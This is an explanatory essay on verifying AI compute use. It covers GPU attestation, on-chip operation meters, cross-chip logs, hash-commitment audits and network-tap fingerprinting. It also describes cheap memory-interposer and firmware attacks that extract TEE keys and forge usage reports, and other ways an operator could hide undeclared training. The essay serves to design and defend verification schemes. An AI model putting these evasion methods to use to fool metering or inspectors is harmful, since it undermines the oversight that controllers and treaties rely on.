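NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists what a verifier learns about each GPU. None of the 31 entries in the current version gives the number of operations the GPU has performed. The entries include the GPU's model and identity, its driver and firmware versions, whether the certificates are valid and the nonce matches, and whether the debugging functions are on.

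*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes attestation as a signed measurement of the software loaded at launch. Suppose two H100s start with the same firmware and settings. One sits idle for a month while the other trains a model at 10¹⁵ operations a second, for a total of about 2.6 × 10²¹ operations. Their attestation reports at the end of the month would differ in identity and nonce, but would not show which GPU had done the training.

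Software that has passed attestation could do the counting instead. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that records what an AI program does inside a TEE. The system hashes the inputs and outputs of a task, such as fine-tuning a model, and puts the hashes in the CPU's signed statement together with the GPU's attestation. This slowed common tasks on an H100 by less than 11%. A program that counted operations could report its total in the same way, and the verifier would know that approved software had produced the number.

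But that program would count only the work it ran itself. An operator can turn the GPU's confidential mode on or off, and the change takes effect at the next reset. An operator could therefore turn it off, train a model for three weeks, then turn it back on and run the approved program for the fourth week. The program would correctly report one week's work, and the attestation would be valid. To measure the whole month's work, a controller needs a meter that runs in every mode.

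Confidential mode also makes detailed measurement harder. Asad and Grunseid found that the mode disables NVIDIA's tools for tracing what a GPU is running and makes fine-grained timers unreliable. NVIDIA restricts both because they could leak information about a customer's private work. A meter would have to report the total amount of computation without revealing how the program reached it.

### What a trustworthy meter would need

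The performance counters in today's AI chips would be poor measures of how much a chip has computed. Anyone with administrator rights on the server can reset, forge or suppress the readings, according to *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026). An administrator could change a reading of 9,000 to 900 before it reaches the monitor, or send nothing.

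Signing the readings would prevent changes in transit, and the monitor could treat a missing reading as a violation. Neither measure helps if the administrator resets the counter before the chip signs the reading, so a meter first needs a counter that can only go up.

The chip must also keep its count when it loses power. Flash memory keeps data without power, but it is slow to write and wears out, so O'Gara and colleagues suggest saving the count at intervals, such as once an hour. An owner could prevent the chip from ever saving its count by cutting the power every 59 minutes. One defence is a capacitor that holds enough energy to save the count when the power fails. Another is to add a full hour's work to the count every time the chip starts. On a chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, this would overcount an honest owner's use by up to 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations after each crash.

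Rollback is as much a danger here as for licenses and one-time keys, because restoring an old copy of the chip's memory would erase recent work from the count. Fuses are again too scarce to prevent this fully. If 100 fuses had to last five years, a rollback could still hide up to about 18 days of full-speed work.

The monitor must also know which chip a reading came from, so the signed message should contain the chip's identity and a nonce as well as the count. O'Gara and colleagues point out that protecting the counter and the signing circuit separately is not enough, because an attacker could alter the count in transit between them. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) proposes recognising an individual GPU by small differences in its memory's response times, without a key from its maker. That might help expose a copied key, but it wouldn't supply a count.

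Finally, the parties have to count operations in the same way. AI models spend most of their computation on matrix multiplication, which consists of multiplying pairs of numbers and adding up the results. Multiplying two matrices with 32,768 rows and columns takes about 35 trillion multiply-and-add steps. A meter could record these as 35 trillion operations, or as 70 trillion if it counts each multiplication and addition separately. One meter could therefore record 6 × 10²⁴ operations for a training run, which is below the EU's threshold, while another records 1.2 × 10²⁵ for the same run, which is above it. The parties would also have to decide whether an operation on 8-bit numbers counts as much as one on 16-bit numbers, since the 16-bit operation takes more work.

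### Timing a GPU from outside

Monfared and colleagues looked for a way to measure GPU use without trusting the counters, the firmware or the server. They send the GPU puzzles and time its answers, since a GPU busy with undeclared work should answer late.

They tried three kinds of puzzle that keep the GPU calculating:

- **Hash puzzles:** the GPU tries inputs until it finds one whose hash is below a target.
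- **Sequential puzzles:** each step needs the result of the previous one, so adding processors doesn't speed up a puzzle.
- **Matrix puzzles:** the GPU multiplies large matrices on its tensor cores, the circuits that do most of the arithmetic in AI training.

The GPU returned puzzle answers more slowly when it was also running a language model, and larger models generally caused longer delays. But the puzzles have to run continuously, so they use extra power and slow down legitimate work.

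The time it takes to solve a hash puzzle also depends on luck. It follows an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean, so a single late answer means little. The average of 100 answers would still typically be off by about 10%, and reducing the error to 1% would take 10,000 answers.

The fourth test checks the GPU's memory. The challenger fills a large block of it with random data and later, at unpredictable moments, asks for a hash that requires reading the data. An owner who has moved the data elsewhere to make room for a model must fetch it over a slower connection. With a 60-gigabyte block on an H100, this delayed the answer by more than 350 milliseconds, enough to tell easily that the data had been moved. Running a 72-billion-parameter language model forced part of the block out of the GPU's memory and made the answers late.

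This test uses little power because it runs only occasionally, but the random data stays in memory between checks, leaving only 20 of an H100's 80 gigabytes for useful work. The test is therefore better suited to checking that chips are idle, as a treaty might require, than to metering chips in normal use. Even when chips are supposed to be idle, an owner could run a small model in those 20 gigabytes and still answer on time.

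The timing tests have other weaknesses. Monfared and colleagues did not calculate how often the tests would flag an honest owner or miss a dishonest one. The tests also can't distinguish two GPUs of the same model, so an owner might use an undeclared H100 to answer the puzzles while the declared one trains. Above all, a late answer is evidence that a GPU was busy but doesn't indicate how many operations it performed.

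### Three places to put a meter

A precise count would have to come from the chip itself or from hardware attached to it. Ansari compares three designs:

| Design | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Existing performance counters, adapted for metering | The circuits are already on the chip, so this costs least | Firmware can reach the counters, which engineers designed for debugging |
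| Thousands of embedded security blocks | An attacker has no single lock to defeat | The blocks lie all over the chip, with no protective case around them |
| A flexHEG processor in a tamper-resistant enclosure | One processor is easier to protect | It is a single point of failure, and its effect on speed is unknown |

The designs also measure different things. Performance counters can count arithmetic operations directly. Petrie's embedded blocks count whatever passes through them, which may be packets of data. A controller would then need to convert the packet count into a number of arithmetic operations, and the conversion might vary between programs. A flexHEG processor can inspect the data entering and leaving the chip, but it still needs a way to determine how much arithmetic the chip did in between.

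Ansari suggests starting with adapted counters for domestic rules and cooperative cloud providers, and using enclosed processors where the parties trust each other less. This seems reasonable, because a cloud company that fears losing its license is less likely to attack its own chips than a government that plans to break a treaty. Neither kind of meter is ready. Ansari classes on-chip metering as "requires R&D" and cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, then four more years before enough chips have it.

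In *Part II* of their series on flexHEG, Petrie and Aarne (2025) estimate a similar range of 3.7 to 7.9 years for chips with built-in flexHEG hardware to replace other chips in the most advanced AI development, counting from when a manufacturer starts work. Adding hardware to existing chips could be faster. They think the most promising part to replace is the network card, which connects a chip to others in the data center, because data entering and leaving the chip passes through it.

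### Counting one model across many chips

The EU's threshold concerns how much computation went into a particular model, which can't be determined from a chip's lifetime total. Thousands of chips may work on one model, and a single chip may work on several, so adding up every chip's total gives only an upper limit for any one model.

Petrie and Aarne propose that each chip's flexHEG hardware keep a log of every chip whose work could have influenced the data it holds, with the number of operations each one performed. When a chip sends data, the hardware attaches its log. The receiving chip adds any new chips to its own log and, for chips already listed, keeps the higher number.

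The separate entries prevent double counting. Suppose chips A and B exchange results three times:

| Step | Both logs afterwards | Total if each chip kept only one number |
|---|---|---|
| A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B | A: 2,000 | B has 2,000 |
| B performs 1,000 operations and sends the result back | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 | A has 2,000 + 3,000 = 5,000 |
| A performs 500 more and sends the result to B | A: 2,500; B: 1,000 | B has 3,000 + 5,500 = 8,500 |

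The logs give the correct total of 3,500. With only one number, B would count A's first 2,000 operations again each time they came back. Chips in a training run exchange data constantly, so that number would soon be useless.

Before a new job, the operator switches each chip off to erase its data, and the chip restarts with a new identity and a count of zero. Each chip's log entry takes about 28 bytes, so a log covering a million chips would take roughly 30 megabytes. That is small compared with the gigabytes that chips often send one another, but it would make short messages much larger. Petrie and Aarne suggest that some chips could summarise the counts of whole groups.

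A developer could try to hide earlier computation by saving a half-trained model, restarting the chips and loading the model again as if it were ordinary data. The new log would omit everything done before the restart. To prevent this, Petrie and Aarne suggest that an auditor could inspect incoming data and approve its hash, or the hardware could accept only data whose hash was recorded long enough ago. If the required delay were three months and each job were limited to 10²⁶ operations, reaching 10²⁷ would take ten jobs. Petrie and Aarne put the total delay at 30 months or more, but ten jobs have only nine gaps between them, so the delays would add up to 27 months.

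The delay would also affect honest developers, who often restart from a saved model after a fault or fine-tune one they recently finished. They could avoid it by exporting each model with its signed log, so the next job would continue the old count.

The method combines counts from many chips but doesn't make any of them accurate. Petrie and Aarne assume that the flexHEG hardware can measure how many operations its chip has performed, perhaps from the performance counters, the programs the chip ran or its power use. If A's counter showed 200 operations instead of 2,000, every log that included A would be wrong. The logs may also miss discarded work, such as failed attempts at writing training examples, because a chip never sends discarded results to another chip.

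### Attesting many GPUs at once

The flexHEG count works only if all data passing between chips carries a log. Today's attestation is less ambitious, but it also has to cover more than one chip. O'Gara and colleagues note that a trusted report from one GPU may reveal little about a job that runs on thousands.

On servers from the H100's generation, confidential mode can cover several GPUs if one customer gets the whole group, including the switches that carry data between the GPUs. NVIDIA's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example* describes a check of the GPUs, the switches and how they are connected.

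Blackwell servers can divide their GPUs among several customers. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) tested a server with eight B300 GPUs, which its operator could split into groups of one, two, four or eight. Two customers could each use a separate pair at the same time without seeing the other's GPUs. The GPUs within a pair exchanged data at 510 gigabytes a second. A software bug on the server kept Yin and Wang from testing calculations on a full group of eight. Some software setups don't allow this splitting. In *Configuring Multi-GPU Passthrough Support*, for example, NVIDIA tells operators to assign all of a server's GPUs and switches to one virtual machine.

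Sharing the switches leaves customers unable to verify part of the system. The server's operator runs a program called Fabric Manager, which sets up the groups and the routing tables that determine where the switches send data. Yin and Wang found that customers can verify the CPU's TEE and each GPU, and can see whether their connections appear healthy, but can't verify which version of Fabric Manager is running, how the operator configured it or what the routing tables contain. NVIDIA provides attestation for the firmware in its switches, but approved firmware can still follow a routing table that the customer would object to.

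A cloud customer may be willing to trust the provider on this point, but a controller checking the provider has less reason to. An operator might report four unrelated jobs on four pairs of GPUs after setting up the switches so that all eight could train one model. To address this, Yin and Wang suggest running Fabric Manager inside a virtual machine that can itself be attested, and signing the routing tables.

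The same problem is larger in NVIDIA's next generation, Vera Rubin, which joins 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in one rack. NVIDIA says its confidential mode extends across the whole rack. The June 2026 programme of CC Summit (2026), a confidential computing conference, included a talk on the challenge of attesting all the parts of a rack as one system. A site that NVIDIA is planning with the company Noetra would have 27,500 of these GPUs, or about 382 racks. A controller would need to combine the evidence from all the racks and find out how they are connected before it could tell which GPUs had worked on the same model.

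## How has hardware attestation been broken, and what follows for metering?

A signed usage report is reliable only if the signing key stays secret, and a metered company or state keeps that key in its own building. In 2025, two teams of researchers published three cheap ways to get secrets out of processors that run TEEs. All three use an *interposer*, a small circuit board that sits between a server's processor and its memory.

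The attacks affect Intel's SGX, which protects a single program, and two TEEs that protect whole virtual machines, Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP.

| Attack | Systems tested | Memory | What the researchers could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | SGX on third-generation Intel Xeon processors | DDR4 | Read secrets, including attestation keys |
| Battering RAM | SGX and SEV-SNP | DDR4 | Read and alter data in SGX's protected memory |
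| TEE.fail | SGX and TDX on fifth-generation Xeon; SEV-SNP on AMD's Zen 5 | DDR5 | Read attestation keys on Intel systems, and a program's signing keys on AMD's |

According to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*, the difference in memory matters because the latest TEEs, including those that NVIDIA's GPU attestation relies on, use DDR5.

The equipment is cheap. KU Leuven, the Belgian university where part of the Battering RAM team works, puts the cost of that interposer at under 50 euros. Chuang, Seto and colleagues kept the cost of their *TEE.fail* setup below $1,000, mostly by buying old laboratory equipment second-hand. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000. TEE.fail also requires control of the server's operating system, which an owner already has.

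### Why encryption didn't protect the keys

A TEE encrypts its data before sending it to the memory modules, so a person who taps the wires sees only scrambled values. But the encryption in these server processors is *deterministic*, which means that the same data at the same address always produces the same scrambled value until the encryption key changes. An observer who sees a value repeat at an address under the same key knows that the data is the same without decrypting it. An observer who works out what some of the scrambled values stand for can recognise them later, which can be enough to reveal a key while a program is using it.

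The memory encryption also has no integrity check, which would let the processor detect altered data, and no replay protection, which would let it detect old data.

Intel's earlier version of SGX, for personal computers, did better because its encryption changed with every write, but it covered at most 512 megabytes of memory, while the server version had to cover up to a terabyte. Sakurai (2026) notes in *TEE Anchor* that Intel dropped the older version partly because it was slow. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that an update cannot change the encryption in existing processors, and Sakurai thinks waiting for better hardware is unrealistic.

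### Signing a false usage report

Chuang and colleagues took keys from Intel machines that had every security update and that Intel's attestation rated as fully trusted. With these keys, they could sign a report that a virtual machine was running inside TDX when it had no protection. They also presented the attestation of a GPU in another computer as their own, which let them run AI programs outside any TEE while passing NVIDIA's attestation.

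Suppose a controller relies on a program that runs inside a TEE, counts operations and signs a total each month. The owner extracts the signing key from server 12 and stops running the program. In June the controller sends the nonce 60418. The owner's own software signs a reply containing that nonce, the hash of the approved program and a total of 2 × 10²¹ operations, although the server's eight GPUs performed 2 × 10²². The signature verifies, the nonce is fresh and the hash is correct, so the controller cannot tell from the report that the approved program stopped running weeks ago.

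A counter and signing key inside the GPU would be harder to reach. An H100's memory is in the same package as the processor, with no slot for an interposer, and none of the three attacks extracted a key from a GPU. This is some reason to prefer a meter on the GPU to one that runs as software on the server's CPU, but the other physical attacks that O'Gara and colleagues describe might still compromise the GPU's key.

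### The attacks of 2026

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) showed how an attacker can exploit the missing protection against replay. The attack uses an interposer that drops some of the processor's writes to memory, so the processor keeps reading the old data as if it were new. On Intel's TDX, this let the researchers forge attestation reports. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* puts the cost at under $200 and describes the effect on AMD's SEV-SNP as more limited.

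The same weakness could affect a meter, though De Meulemeester and colleagues did not test one. If a metering program raises its count from 9,000 to 9,100 and the new number never reaches memory, the program will next read 9,000. It would then use a genuine, unstolen key to sign a count that is too low. Used licenses and one-time keys have the same rollback problem.

Intel recommends using the optional integrity check on its fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors to defend against attacks like Battering RAM. An integrity check does not stop an observer from recognising repeated values, and it can't detect out-of-date data unless the processor keeps a separate record of what it last wrote.

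Other attacks in 2026 needed no physical access. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports that researchers at ETH Zurich forged AMD attestation reports using software alone, with a 100% success rate. AMD's design relied on the motherboard's firmware to lock certain settings at start-up, but the server's operator controls that firmware. AMD has issued updates that fix the flaw.

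An update may not be enough to restore trust in AMD's older EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP. AMD gives each chip a secret seed and derives the chip's attestation keys from it through a hash chain, much like Lamport's chain of passwords. Newer firmware receives a value closer to the start of the chain, so an attacker who breaks into old firmware can't calculate the key for a newer version. This design should let an update restore trust.

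In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) extracted the seed itself, which let them calculate the key for any firmware version. They relied on a flaw in the chip's permanent start-up code, which AMD had disclosed in 2021, and on fuses that AMD had protected against reading but not writing. AMD replied that no action was necessary, because the attack depends on the older flaw. But nobody can change the start-up code in chips already sold, and a new firmware version doesn't replace the seed.

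One of Shen and Qin's two methods was to burn their own public key into the chip, which then accepted firmware they had signed. Licensing schemes could be vulnerable to the same attack. Petrie suggests using fuses to record used licenses permanently, and a designer might also store the controller's public key in them. An owner who can write to those fuses can then install a different controller's key. Building the public key into the wiring, as in Petrie's off-switch, avoids this particular danger.

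### The chip makers' reply

AMD states in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations for the memory attacks, because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel takes the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025), and both companies responded similarly to DDRop. Intel advises people who rely on a TEE to find out how well the machine's owner protects it physically.

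The security writer Bruce Schneier disagrees. In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), he argues that these technologies are supposed to protect against physical access. Their main selling point is that customers need not trust the cloud company, which has physical access to every machine it rents out.

*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to the technology, describes the compromise that cloud customers accept. They distrust the cloud company as the operator of the server's software but trust it not to attack the hardware. This can be reasonable because software attacks may come from an intruder or a single dishonest administrator, whereas fitting an interposer means getting past guards and cameras. A cloud company that attacked its own customers would also risk losing its business.

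Guards don't reliably protect a meter from physical attack, because the owner gains from a false reading and can tell the guards to let a technician through. Gloria Z (2026) argues in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that under a treaty, the audited party would hold the chips, so the physical attacks that Intel and AMD exclude from their threat models would be among the most likely.

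Some blockchain networks let anyone join from any location by presenting a valid attestation, even though the chip makers had said the hardware needed a trustworthy host. Chuang and colleagues broke the protections of several such systems, including one that handles millions of dollars in transactions each month.

### How far does one stolen key reach?

Intel and AMD give each processor its own attestation keys, with certificates that link each key to its processor. A false report signed with a key stolen from one server therefore identifies that server's processor. If the controller keeps a register of processors and accepts one report from each, the owner can use the stolen key to falsify only that server's figures. If the controller checks only that each report came from some genuine processor, it could accept false reports for hundreds of servers, all signed with the same key.

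An attack on one machine does more damage when machines share a key. The blockchain network Secret, which handles confidential transactions, gave all its validating computers the same master key. Chuang and colleagues extracted the key by attacking one computer, and could then break the confidentiality of the whole network. A metering scheme that put the same key in every chip would have this weakness too.

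A design flaw can affect a whole product line even if every chip has a different key. Each Milan processor has its own seed, so an attacker must extract the seeds one by one. But the attack uses only software, so an owner with 1,000 Milan servers could presumably automate it.

Theft of the key a chip maker uses to certify its processors would be even worse. As Gloria Z points out, anyone who can certify keys can produce valid reports without a chip. The controller would then have to stop trusting every certificate made with that key, including those of honest owners.

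An owner may not need to attack thousands of servers. Gloria Z considers a data center with 10,000 GPUs that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. If its owner hid 1% of the computation, the hidden part would take roughly 100 days to reach 10²⁴ operations, the strict limit in a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US research group. The owner could do the hidden work on 100 GPUs, which would fit in 13 eight-GPU servers.

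Reaching the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ in the same time would take 1,000 GPUs, or 125 servers. Even if each server took an hour to attack, one technician could finish in about three weeks. The owner's main difficulty would be keeping the work secret from employees and inspectors.

### Cancelling a stolen key

Chip makers publish lists of keys that verifiers should no longer accept. Chuang and colleagues ran a bot that made fake attestation reports with a genuine key, which Intel then revoked. Intel published its response to TEE.fail on 28 October 2025 and later asked verifiers to check that their copy of the list was dated after 9 November, by which time it had revoked the bot's key. The sample verification program supplied with the bot still accepted the fakes because it used a saved copy of the old list.

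This case was unusually easy because the researchers had announced the theft. An owner who extracts a key to cheat a meter will not announce it, and the false reports look the same as true ones. The controller would need another reason to suspect cheating, such as a server that uses far more electricity than its reported work requires, or two contradictory reports from one processor.

Regular updates could limit how long a secretly stolen key remains useful. Attestation keys change with each security update, according to Sakurai, so a controller that refused reports from outdated machines would force a thief to attack the server again after each update. Updates would not work against someone who had extracted the seed from a Milan processor. The controller would have to reject that processor permanently, or reject all Milan processors if it couldn't tell which ones had lost their seeds.

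Sakurai proposes a way to revoke machines without waiting for the chip maker. The organisation that runs a group of servers signs a certificate for each processor's identity, and a verifier checks that this identity matches the one in the attestation report. The organisation can revoke a machine at any time by withdrawing its certificate. In Sakurai's tests, the extra check took about five milliseconds. Intel has a similar scheme for its own processors, and AMD has one for registered cloud companies.

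SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* describes a different problem that the certificate might also help against. A customer can check the attestation of a genuine server but end up with an encrypted connection to another machine. Researchers tried seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. With Sakurai's scheme, a customer can at least require that the attestation report come from a processor belonging to a particular organisation.

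Sakurai assumes that this organisation is trustworthy and does not consider attacks on machines in its care. But a metered company could extract the key from server 12 and still truthfully certify that the server belongs to it. For metering, the certificates would have to come from someone else, perhaps an inspectorate that had visited the site and recorded every processor.

### Seals and inspections

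Nobody knows how to build a chip that no owner can break into, so Ansari argues for a standard of *tamper evidence* instead. The model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors accept that a state could interfere with the equipment monitoring its nuclear material, and try to make sure they would find out.

Suppose inspectors put a numbered seal on each of the 1,250 servers that hold 10,000 GPUs, and the owner secretly opens 13 of the servers. If the inspectors later check 100 servers at random, they have a 66% chance of finding at least one broken seal. If they check 300, the chance is 97%. If the owner had opened 125 servers, checking 100 would almost certainly reveal a broken seal.

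The inspectors need the seals because they may find no sign of tampering inside the servers. KU Leuven warns that an attacker can use Battering RAM without leaving a trace, and an owner who has a key can remove the interposer before an inspection. The seals must also be hard to copy or replace.

Repairs complicate sealing servers, because a technician has to open a server to replace a failed memory module. In a large data center this would happen often, so a broken seal would usually have an innocent explanation. Inspectors could watch every repair, or the owner could set failed servers aside until the next inspection. Either would probably cost little compared with the price of the GPUs.

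The software attacks of 2026 are a more serious problem for this approach, because an owner could run them remotely without breaking a seal. Inspectors could overwrite each server's firmware with an official copy, as AMD recommends to Milan owners who fear tampering. That would remove malicious firmware but wouldn't make a stolen seed secret again. Seals therefore work best on processors with no known software attack, but a controller may learn of an attack long after an owner has found it.

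### Redundant blocks and self-erasing cases

The thousands of security blocks in Petrie's off-switch are less vulnerable to key theft than a meter that signs reports, because the main version keeps no secret on the chip. As long as the locks work, the licenses issued limit how much computation can be done, and a stolen attestation key can't change the controller's own records of those licenses.

Redundancy is less useful for reports. If 10,000 blocks each keep an accurate count but one key signs the total, an attacker who steals that key can sign a false total regardless of the counts. Letting each block sign its own count would fix this but, as with signed license requests, would put thousands of private keys on the chip.

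A third approach is to enclose the hardware in a case that erases its keys when somebody opens it, as hardware security modules do. Rob Stubbs, a commenter on Schneier's post, thought that protecting a whole server from physical attack would need similar mechanisms, because a processor can hardly do it alone. The flexHEG design would put such mechanisms around each AI chip.

The case has to surround everything that handles the keys. A case around the processor alone would leave exposed the wires to the memory modules, where all the interposer attacks took place. The sensors also need their own power supply, or an owner could disable them by unplugging the server before opening the case. If the sensors are so sensitive that a knock during delivery can erase the keys, honest owners will lose working chips, but sensors that don't respond to small disturbances may let in a patient attacker, especially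 one who can buy many cases to practise on.

How well these defences work depends on who is cheating. Seals may be enough for a cloud company that fears losing its license. Smugglers will not let inspectors in, and an interposer costs a few hundred dollars, which is trivial next to the price of the chips. Seals are useless against them, so the controller has to rely on a lock that withstands attack or find the chips by other means.

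A state can afford to attack many enclosures. It might also pressure a chip maker within its borders to certify false keys, which would let it cheat without opening any servers. Gloria Z concludes that a treaty probably can't rely only on chip makers from one country. The attestation keys in most AI servers currently come from Intel, AMD and NVIDIA, which are all American companies.

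## Can hash commitments show that reported usage was true and complete?

If an owner has extracted a chip's signing key, a controller can't tell a false usage report from a true one. Some researchers therefore propose checking the work itself. The *prover*, which operates the chips, commits to records of their work. The *verifier* later chooses some of those records at random and has the work they describe repeated.

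### Commit, challenge, recompute

Suppose a company ran 40,000 jobs on 3 March. Its record of each job contains the inputs, the model, the settings and the output. The check then takes three steps:

1. That evening, the company hashes every record, joins the hashes into a hash tree and sends the root to the verifier. It keeps the records.
2. In April, the verifier picks 300 job numbers at random. The company gives those records to a checking facility that both sides trust, with the hashes that connect each record to the root.
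3. The facility runs each job again and compares the new output with the recorded one. The verifier learns only whether they match.

The company has to commit before it knows which jobs the verifier will pick. Otherwise it could prepare 300 honest records and invent the rest. CoIn's audits of token bills also require the commitment to come first, but they check whether hidden reasoning looks plausible rather than repeating the work.

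A small sample can be enough to find a false record. If a share *f* of the records is false and the verifier checks *n* records, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. For example, if 1% of the records are false, the chance that 299 checks all miss them is 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%, so 299 checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

The number of checks depends on the share of false records, but not on how many records there are. This keeps checking cheap at large sites, where even a small share can conceal a lot of work. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses the example of a fleet of 200,000 GPUs that answers 17 billion requests a day:

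| Share of records that are false | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one | False records a day in this fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 1.7 billion |
| 1% | 299 | 170 million |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 17 million |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 1.7 million |

Some records also matter much more than others. A prover who disguised an entire training run as one record among 17 billion would almost certainly escape detection. The verifier would do better to sample pieces of work that each took about the same amount of computation, so that a larger deception would span more pieces and be more likely to be sampled.

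### Snapshots of a training run

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), whose title refers to a language model, applied this method to training. In its design, each AI chip's firmware occasionally copies the model weights in the chip's memory, hashes the copy and keeps the hash for inspectors. Weights are the numbers that a model learns during training. A chip in a large training run holds millions of them or more, so their hash can identify the run. The firmware takes these snapshots at random moments, about once every ten days in Shavit's calculations, so that the prover can't swap in innocent weights beforehand.

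The developer keeps a *training transcript*, which contains the training data in order, the settings and a series of saved versions of the model. When an inspector finds a hash on a chip, the developer must produce the transcript that led to it. A cluster that both sides trust then loads one saved version, repeats the training up to the next and checks that the result is close enough to the version in the transcript. It does this for only a few segments, because repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original.

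Inspectors would check only a sample of the chips. Suppose the limit is about 10²⁵ operations and they want a 90% chance of catching a run twice that size within 30 days. Shavit calculates that they would need to check about 770 chips a year if the owner has 100,000, and about 77,000 if the owner has 10 million, because the forbidden run would use a smaller share of the chips. Shavit estimates that 232 inspectors would be enough for a world with 10 million somewhat faster chips, compared with the 280 inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

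The transcript is the weak point of Shavit's check, which builds on *proof of learning*, a 2021 method that lets developers show they trained a model by having someone repeat parts of the training. Other researchers later forged transcripts that passed that method's checks. Shavit's verifier has an even harder task, because the prover knows the true transcript and may be willing to use more computing on a forgery than on the original run.

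Some rules would make forgery harder. One could require every run to start from random weights that anyone can regenerate from a short number, to stop a developer from passing off one long run as several short ones. Developers could also commit to their training data before they know the weights at the next snapshot. This is harder with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns partly from its own attempts, because much of the data doesn't exist beforehand. Shavit left the search for a provably secure method to future research.

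### Work that nobody recorded

A hash commitment doesn't make a record accurate, and it can't reveal work that the prover never recorded. Suppose a company has 10,000 GPUs, keeps honest records for 8,000 of them and trains a secret model on the other 2,000. Every record the verifier challenges will pass, because the verifier can choose only from the records the company kept.

A verifier who knows how many GPUs the company has might ask what the other 2,000 were doing, but the company could invent work for them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes several ways to do this. The company could claim to have run a job more times than it did. It could submit code full of calculations that don't affect the result, and then not run those calculations. It could say that a large model wrote answers that a calculation using much less compute can predict. The useless calculations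 appear to be the hardest to deal with.

Recomputing a job wouldn't expose all of these tricks, because it shows only that certain inputs lead to a certain output, not which chips did the work or when. To check those details, the verifier needs records that the prover didn't write.

### Fingerprinting a cluster's traffic

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes getting these records from the cluster's network connections. A gateway on every link between the cluster and the outside world would hash all traffic in both directions. The verifier would receive the hashes immediately, and the prover would store the traffic. If the verifier later challenged a hash, the prover would have to produce the matching traffic and explain it.

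The gateway has to satisfy two parties who distrust each other's chips. In the working paper, Cankaya advises against trying to design one chip that both would trust. Nuclear arms control researchers tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust and succeeded only with extremely simple circuits.

The gateway relies on fibre splitters instead. The simplest kind is made of fused glass fibres, so light entering one leaves through two. Inspectors can check it under a microscope. The verifier's device calculates the hashes, and a splitter gives the prover a copy of everything that device sends. The prover recalculates the hashes and confirms that nothing else went out. The verifier's device could still hide a message in the timing or brightness of the light, so the prover's equipment retransmits the hashes on its own schedule. Another splitter lets the verifier check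 that the prover didn't change them.

The prover might also hide data in parts of network messages that can hold almost any value, such as port numbers. The gateway overwrites these with random numbers. If one party chose the numbers alone, it could hide data in them, so the prover and verifier choose them together. Each commits to a secret number, then both reveal them. The gateway compares the two numbers in binary and writes a 1 where the digits differ and a 0 where they match, so 1011 and 0110 give 1101. The result is random as long as at least one party chose its number at random.

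Nobody has built the complete gateway yet. A software simulation of the part that cleans the messages handled 39 megabits a second, while a typical data center link carries 100 gigabits a second. Other researchers have built a similar cleaning device that works at the link's full speed, so that speed looks achievable. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months.

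### One answer, from prompt to audit

Cankaya's working paper describes a complete system built around such network taps. Suppose a customer asks a language model to translate a letter. The model runs on a group of a few hundred chips whose only outside connections pass through taps.

1. The prompt goes in and the translation comes out, mixed with everyone else's traffic. The tap hashes the traffic in groups of messages, without knowing what they contain.
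2. The prover and verifier both receive the hashes and note the time. The tap doesn't add its own timestamps, because the last digits could contain a hidden message.
3. The prover stores the traffic and writes an entry in a list of claims. It might state that hashes 7,204,110 to 7,204,131 cover one prompt and its answer, and give the model, software and hardware used.
4. Weeks later, the verifier happens to challenge those hashes. The prover sends the stored traffic to a sealed auditing room inside the data center.
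5. The room contains three independent computer systems. The prover trusts one, the verifier trusts another, and a third party trusts the last. Each system checks the traffic against the hashes, runs the model again and compares the translations.
6. Each system also checks that the agreement allows the model and this use of it. If all three reach the same verdict, the room releases it, and the customer's letter stays inside.

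If the prover can't supply traffic that matches the hashes, it fails immediately. If the translation produces a different result, someone has to find out why. If the three systems disagree, nothing leaves the room until someone investigates.

The computers that make these decisions should be as simple as possible, but running a language model takes powerful chips that the verifier may not trust. Cankaya proposes giving those chips the prompt but withholding the prover's translation. Without the translation, a chip can't copy the expected answer and has to do the calculation.

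Cankaya wants all this equipment to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. Like seals on servers, the equipment would deter only a government or company that fears being caught.

### Messages hidden in the answers

A prover could also smuggle out results in its answers. For example, it might secretly train a model inside the cluster, then encode the weights in the wording of answers to customers it controls. The tap would hash those answers like any others.

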